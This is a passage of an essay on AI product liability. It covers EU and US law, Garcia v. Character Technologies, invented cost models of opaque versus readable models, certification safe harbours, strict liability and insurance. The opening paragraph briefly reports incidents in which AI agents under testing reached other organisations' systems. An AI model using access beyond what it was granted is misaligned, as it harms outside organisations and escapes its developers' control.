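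The European Parliament debated reviving it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI firms to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) gives as one reason for the renewed interest a series of incidents in which AI agents that developers were still testing reportedly reached other organisations' systems. The new product liability rules compensate only individuals, so those organisations could not claim under them.

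The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets safety duties according to risk. Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that breaking its mandatory safety requirements leads to a presumption of defect. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and other regulated products, to have automatic logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. A victim could show that a log was missing much more easily than why a network failed.

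The Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission's original proposal put the latest start at December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until the duties apply, breaking them cannot trigger the presumption that a product is defective, though breaking an existing safety rule for machinery or medical devices still can.

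### Whether a chatbot is a product in America

American courts have to decide whether software is a product state by state, and often feature by feature. The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

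The recitals of the European Directive make a similar distinction, treating software as a product but not information. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design determines what it writes. It also gives plaintiffs a reason to sue over the features around the model, such as age checks and missing controls, because a claim about a particular reply may count as a claim about content. Plaintiffs in such a suit don't have to explain how the neural network works, so the suit puts little pressure on a firm to make the network interpretable.

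State governments can sue over AI apps without having to show that an app is a product. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. The proposed AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue their developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

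American law is also less settled than European law about faults that appear after the sale. Frank Ramos, a Miami lawyer who defends companies, discusses the problem in an article for CLM, an association for insurance and litigation professionals. He expects plaintiffs to argue that the maker should have monitored its model and stepped in when it drifted, and makers to answer that the product was sound when sold and outside events changed it. He thinks both arguments have merit. Under the Directive, the second argument fails wherever the maker still controls the software.

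### A safer alternative that is less accurate

Ramos reports that plaintiffs have begun to argue that a model's opacity is a design defect. They can propose safer designs, including an interpretable model, a log of the factors behind each decision, and a human override when the system's confidence is low. He advises defence lawyers to reply that an interpretable model is not a reasonable alternative if it misses a tumour that the opaque model finds.

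The reply is sound when the plaintiff wants to replace the opaque model with a readable one. Suppose that hands come too close to a saw's blade 10,000 times. The camera network misses 20 of these cases, and the readable points table, which is poor at spotting gloves, misses 300. Replacing the network with the table would injure 280 more people, so no jury should find the table safer.

A plaintiff can propose using both models instead, so that the blade stops if either one detects a hand. If the table catches 15 of the network's 20 misses, only five people are hurt. But the table also stops the saw for pale boards. If that causes 200 extra stops at $100 each, they cost $20,000, or about $1,300 for each injury prevented, which is far less than Osorio's award of $1.5 million. The maker's best answer is that owners whose saws keep stopping may turn the brake off. If the brake were off in just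 one in 600 of these close calls, the extra injuries would outnumber the 15 prevented.

The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have prevented his own injury. He can run the points table on the saw's stored images, which is easy because the table is simple. If he was wearing a dark glove, the table would not have stopped the blade either, and his argument for the alternative fails even if the table would have prevented many other injuries.

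A model's accuracy on past records may not measure its safety, which weakens Ramos's argument about accuracy. The asthma rule in the pneumonia study, for example, fitted the hospitals' records but would have endangered patients. A readable model with that rule removed might score slightly worse and still be safer. A patient's family could then argue that the readable design was the reasonable alternative, because a doctor could have found and removed the rule before anyone relied on it. This argument is much stronger than a general complaint that nobody can explain the network, because it links the opacity to the patient's death.

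Whether a plaintiff can make this argument depends on the task. Readable models have performed nearly as well as opaque ones when the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person, as Caruana's additive model did. For finding tumours in scans, a plaintiff would struggle to name a readable model that comes close, and would do better to propose a log, a second detector or a human check. A log on its own could not have prevented the first injury, though the maker might have learned from it in time to prevent the next.

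Ramos advises firms to record why they chose a deep network over a decision tree, to log every decision with its inputs and the model's confidence, and to review the logs regularly. He writes as a defence lawyer, but the advice would serve a maker in Europe equally well. Keeping records also carries a risk, because plaintiffs can demand them and show the jury any evidence that the firm rejected a safer combined design to save a few dollars per saw.

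## Whether liability could reward interpretable or verifiable AI

A maker's records can help or hurt it in court, and so can a model that experts can interpret. Whether liability rewards the maker for using such a model depends on how often the model harms people and how easily they can prove it.

### What a firm expects to pay

Each time someone uses a product, the maker's expected payout is

payout = r × p × D

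where r is the chance of harm, p is the chance that the injured person can prove the claim, and D is the damages. The figures below are invented. They compare two versions of a program that recommends treatments, with damages of $1 million for each injury.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per use (r) | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Chance of proving the claim (p) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
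| Expected harm per use | $1,000 | $800 |
| Expected payout per use | $300 | $480 |

The readable model injures a fifth fewer patients than the opaque one, but its maker pays out $180 more per use because an expert can show the jury which term in the model was wrong. A maker that considered only its payouts would choose the opaque model.

If courts made claims over the opaque model easier to prove, for instance by presuming a defect, and p rose to 0.9, that model would cost $900 a use and the maker would switch. It would not take that much. The readable model is cheaper whenever

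p(opaque) / p(readable) > r(readable) / r(opaque)

The right-hand side here is 0.8, so the maker switches once p for the opaque model passes 0.48.

The correction can also go too far. Suppose the readable model had a higher harm rate, 0.0012. At p = 0.6 it would cost $720 a use, still less than the opaque model's $900, and the maker would choose the model that injures more people. If p were 0.9 for both models, the readable one would cost $1,080 and the maker would keep the opaque one. Liability works best when claims are equally easy to prove whatever the method, because the maker can then save money only by preventing injuries.

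The formula leaves out legal fees, lost sales and the cost of building each model. Nobody has measured p for real products of the two kinds, so the size of the bias towards opaque models is unknown. A bias in that direction is plausible wherever the victim has to explain what went wrong.

### Buyers with liability of their own

A maker also has to sell its model, often to professionals whom patients or shareholders can sue. In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argue from German and American law that negligence law may soon require doctors and company managers to use explainable models.

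In their account, a doctor has a duty to use a model only if independent studies consistently show that it beats doctors working alone, if it fits into clinical work, and if the clinic can justify the price. They think a model rarely fits into clinical work unless the doctor can follow its reasons well enough to disagree. A doctor may therefore be free to use an opaque model but will seldom be obliged to. They make an exception for a model that is almost never wrong on some measure, such as one that misses fewer than 5 per cent of tumours.

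If an opaque and an explainable model are equally accurate, Hacker and colleagues say doctors must choose the explainable one. Otherwise, doctors have to weigh accuracy against the chance of catching mistakes. Suppose the opaque model makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the explainable one makes 30. If doctors catch 15 of the 30 because they can see the reasons, but only 2 of the 20, then 15 errors reach patients with the explainable model and 18 with the opaque one. If they catch only 5 of the 30, then 25 errors reach patients with the explainable model, and the opaque model is the careful choice.

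The argument depends heavily on doctors catching errors when a model explains its output, and the evidence for that is weak. A list of key factors, for example, might not have alerted doctors to the asthma fault in the pneumonia study. Hacker and colleagues also knew of no court that had considered whether a doctor must use such a model, so they were predicting what judges would decide.

Hacker and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model to detect spam in a set of 5,574 text messages. Naive Bayes, a simple method that scores each word by how often it appears in spam, can beat a random forest, which combines many decision trees, when labelled examples are few. It is also easy to see why Naive Bayes flags a message. "FREE" in capitals appeared 134 times in spam and once in ordinary messages, making it more than 800 times as common in spam after adjusting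 for the larger number of ordinary messages. Flagging every message that contains both "free" and "camcorder" caught no ordinary messages, though it would miss spam about anything else. They deliberately chose an easy task and accept that the most accurate models for images and translation are opaque.

### A law that treats all methods alike

Product liability law formally treats all methods alike, but Lerch argues in *All Agents Created Equal?* that it may be stricter on hand-written rules in practice. Suppose a self-driving car ignores some stop signs because a programmer mistyped a condition. The mistake could kill someone and is easy to fix, so a court weighing risk against the cost of a fix will almost always find a defect. If a learned network misses the same signs, the maker can reply that no network is perfect and that it tested this one thoroughly. Lerch fears that makers will choose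 learned models to escape the stricter scrutiny and that quality will fall.

Lerch makes an exception for behaviour that the law requires without fail. German traffic law requires a self-driving car to put itself into a state of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules. He thinks a maker may have to write that safeguard by hand, because a trained network would only approximate it.

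Lerch's argument assumes that nobody can prove anything about a learned model, but Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of 45 small collision-avoidance networks in 2017. A maker whose network is small enough to check may find it hard to defend a failure that a solver would have found. Lerch was also writing about the European Commission's proposal for the new liability law, and the presumptions in the final version make it harder to use a product's complexity to avoid liability. He gives no example of a firm that chose a learned model to limit its liability. Tesla did replace hand-written code with a network, but its engineers said they did so to improve performance.

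### Who should pay when a person follows the advice

*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) examines how to divide liability between the maker of an algorithm and the person who follows its advice. In its model, the maker chooses how much to spend on quality, and the user decides whether to think the case through herself. If the user judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly, making her pay for all the harm works well, because she will pay less for a worse algorithm, which gives the maker a reason to improve it.

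People often trust algorithms too much. When they do, the maker can charge a high price for poor quality, so it should bear some of the liability. But if the maker bears all the liability, the user has no reason to think for herself. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that the best division puts as much liability as possible on the maker while leaving the user just enough to keep her attentive.

Their model does not include explanations, but an example with invented numbers shows how these could matter. A doctor receives advice that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and causes $50,000 of harm if she follows it. Checking the advice takes $100 of her time and prevents half of this harm, which saves $500 per patient. She believes that the advice is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so she puts the saving at $250. If she bears only part of the liability, she checks only when her share of that $250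 exceeds $100, which means she must bear more than 40 per cent. A readable model that cut the cost of checking to $25 would lower this threshold to 10 per cent. The law could then make the maker pay almost 90 per cent, and the doctor would still check.

A readable model could therefore make it easier to hold makers liable, provided it makes checking less work. Obidzinski and Oytana note that explanations have not been very successful at reducing excessive trust in AI.

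They find that a negligence rule generally works better than any split of the damages between maker and user. Under this rule, the maker pays all the damages if its algorithm falls below a set quality, and otherwise the user pays. A court or regulator must know the right level of quality and be able to measure it. This is difficult for a large network, which is one reason for the proposals to have outside experts certify AI.

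### Firms that would rather not know

A model that reveals dangers may increase liability before it prevents any harm. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) describes a farm that buys a camera system to find weeds or ripe fruit. The same camera can reveal that the crop is contaminated with animal faeces, which can carry dangerous bacteria. Once warned, the farm must stop the harvest or recall the food, both of which are expensive. If it does neither and someone falls ill, the stored warning is evidence of negligence that a farm without the camera would not have to disclose.

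The account comes from interviews with 66 people in and around the food industry, 45 of whom belonged to the research institute that paid for the study. Only a small number described this problem. Some said lawyers may advise against adopting such tools if a firm already complies with the law. Others described firms that collect as much data as they can, hoping to protect their reputations. The interviews are good evidence that the worry exists but cannot show how many firms have acted on it.

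The same worry applies to a readable model. If engineers at a saw maker can see that their points table overlooks dark gloves, they will probably write it down, and a plaintiff's lawyer may read it. Alexander and colleagues discuss one remedy, presuming that a firm fell below the standard of care if it did not use a tool that might have shown the danger. Avoiding such tools would then no longer be cheaper for the firm. They also suggest a temporary "on-ramp" that would limit how long a firm's new data could be used against it. That would protect firms that look for risks, but it could deprive an injured customer of the best evidence.

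Medical device records provide stronger evidence that public information leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept injury reports for 100 categories of device in a system it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that whether reports were public substantially affected whether makers were sued. They also note that lawyers advise makers to be cautious about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because in some states the jury may treat the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A maker that replaces an opaque model with an interpretable one after an accident could face the same argument.

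### What liability has done to innovation

No study has measured whether liability makes firms choose readable models. Several have measured its effect on invention in general, and they do not support the common view that liability simply stifles new products.

The first large study, by Viscusi and Moore in 1993, compared what big American manufacturers spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with their research spending as a share of sales. At low and moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more products. At very high costs the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent. The effect was greater on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if firms were trying to avoid design defects. The study compared different firms at one time, so part of the relationship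 may run the other way, with inventive firms selling riskier products and paying more for insurance.

Viscusi later became more pessimistic. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, he argued that liability hurts new products with uncertain risks the most and often keeps inventions that would reduce accidents off the market.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case in which liability severely disrupted the supply of materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Large chemical companies earned little from implants, and many stopped supplying materials for any implant, including implants that had caused no trouble.

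Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the rest. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers abroad. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not decline. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

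In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they played no part in designing or making. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect.

Their 2024 study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company defended a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the same type. Its patenting did not slow, its other products were unaffected, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries. Suing the firm that designed the product thus delayed new versions but seems to have made them safer, whereas suing the supplier reduced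 invention across a whole field.

Galasso and Luo also cite their earlier finding that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who fear lawsuits may demand safer devices, much as Hacker and colleagues expect them to demand explainable models.

A developer of a general AI model resembles DuPont when it sells to thousands of businesses and only a few use the model in dangerous products. If a saw maker that uses the model goes bankrupt and workers injured by its saws sue the developer instead, the developer may stop selling to makers of machinery. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because start-ups are important in those fields and the harms are hard to predict.

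### Legal protection for certified AI

One proposal would give AI firms some protection from lawsuits if they volunteer for testing by an independent verification organisation and pass. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the testing as a way to show that a firm meets a heightened standard of care in one area of risk, such as children's safety. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general appoint the verifiers for three years at a time. The safe harbour it offered was limited. According to a summary by BillTrack50, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

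The presumption could reward a maker for passing the test even if its model became no safer. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.001 and p is 0.6, so the maker expects to pay $600 per use. To pass the test, the maker cuts the harm rate to 0.0007, and the presumption cuts p to 0.2, which lowers the expected payout to $140. If the test were so weak that the maker passed without changing the model, the expected payout would still fall to $200. Of the $460 the maker saves, $400 therefore comes from the certificate and only $60 from making the model safer.

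The proposal therefore depends on the quality of the tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) stresses how hard it is to build tests that measure what assessors intend. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a poor assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Verifiers may also depend on the firms they check. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI had paid for to investigate a hack at the AI company Hugging Face.

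Supporters can reply that the presumption is rebuttable and that a verifier which certifies dangerous models may lose its appointment. A legislature could also limit the protection to the risk tested. The maker of a saw certified for detecting bare hands would then have no protection if the saw failed to detect a gloved hand.

States have so far been more willing to organise verifiers than to protect firms in court. California's SB 813 stalled in 2025, but ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that lawmakers passed a new version on 30 August 2026. In October, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* listed the new version among the year's enacted laws. Its summary describes working groups on standards for verifiers and a companion law that sets up a register of auditors,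 but mentions no protection in court. Illinois requires annual outside audits of frontier developers, the firms that build the most advanced models.

In April, Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verification proposal, welcomed a Virginia law that orders a study of it. According to Fathom, Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot. A draft bill in Ohio does contain a presumption in favour of verified developers. Citizen Portal reports that a witness at a hearing on the bill compared the idea to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, and expected schools and hospitals to prefer products with a verifier's mark.

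Congress has passed nothing comparable. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The main proposals are at an early stage:

- Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent verification introduced in July.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on verifiers' audits. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes what appears to be the same draft, which would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.
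- Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also override state AI laws.
- A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

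A federal law that overrode the states could undo their work on verification before any court had considered it.

### Proofs as evidence of care

A formal proof is harder to fake than a good test score, and anyone with the right software can check it. In a negligence suit, it could help the maker as evidence of care. Under strict liability, it can still rule out one explanation of the accident. For instance, the proof for the saw's small network shows that it always signals the brake at a measured closeness of 0.8 or more. If the log shows a closeness of 0.9 and the blade kept turning, the fault must lie in the brake or in the machinery that carries the signal. The worker's lawyer then knows where to look, so the proof may help the worker too.

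A proof may cover very little, as it did for the collision-avoidance networks, and a jury that heard the word "proved" might give the proof too much weight. A court can treat the proof as evidence about the stated property alone and ask an expert what that property leaves out. The maker would then have a reason to prove properties close to the harm, such as that no collision occurs over a whole encounter, instead of the ones that are easiest to prove.

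This would reward verifiable models more than readable ones. A network with a provable limit on its output, like the monotonic networks in credit scoring, could earn the benefit even though nobody can read its weights. Solvers run out of time on large networks, so makers could instead prove properties of a small monitor that overrides the network, but they would still have to rely on testing for the rest.

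### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed treating the training and use of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting. The developer would pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if it had been careful and nobody could point to a defect. The victim would have to prove only what caused the harm, so p in the formula would rise for both opaque and readable models. If p were 0.9 for both, the readable model in the first example would save its maker $180 a use, entirely because it injures fewer people.

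Lawsuits cannot adequately deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a firm worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected payout is only $100 million a year. Weil proposes requiring insurance and awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. If such an accident happened once in 100 years on average, punitive damages of $90 billion each time would add the missing $900 million a year to the firm's expected payout. To set the damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and AI experts disagree widely about such estimates.

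The implant case suggests a second difficulty with strict liability, which may drive away suppliers who had little to do with the danger. Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers that took no part in the design. A similar exemption would fit a company that rents out computers, but not the model's developer, whose choices largely determine how dangerous the model is.

### Insurers

Insurers could charge less for safer AI without any new law, but their costs follow the same formula as the maker's. With the figures in the first example, an insurer would pay out $300 per use for the opaque model and $480 for the safer, readable one, so it would charge the maker a higher premium for the readable one.

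Uncertainty can make a readable model cheaper to insure than an opaque one, because insurers add a margin for risks they cannot estimate. If an insurer doubles the price for an opaque model it cannot assess, from $300 to $600 a use, and adds only 20 per cent for a readable model its own experts have checked, from $480 to $576, the readable model is cheaper to insure. An audit could earn the opaque model the same discount, and an insurer with a long claims record, like Swiss Re's for Waymo, may not need an audit.

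New products have no such record, and an insurer may refuse to cover them. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard wording from the data company Verisk have been able to add an exclusion for harm from generative AI to their general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the maker to pay the full cost of its mistakes, which should make a large firm more careful. A small firm may go without cover and be unable to pay its victims.

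The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells insurance for AI agents together with an audit against its own standard. An insurer may be tempted to make its audit easy to attract customers. But unlike a verifier whose certificate only protects the certified firm in court, it has to pay the claims when the audit misses something.
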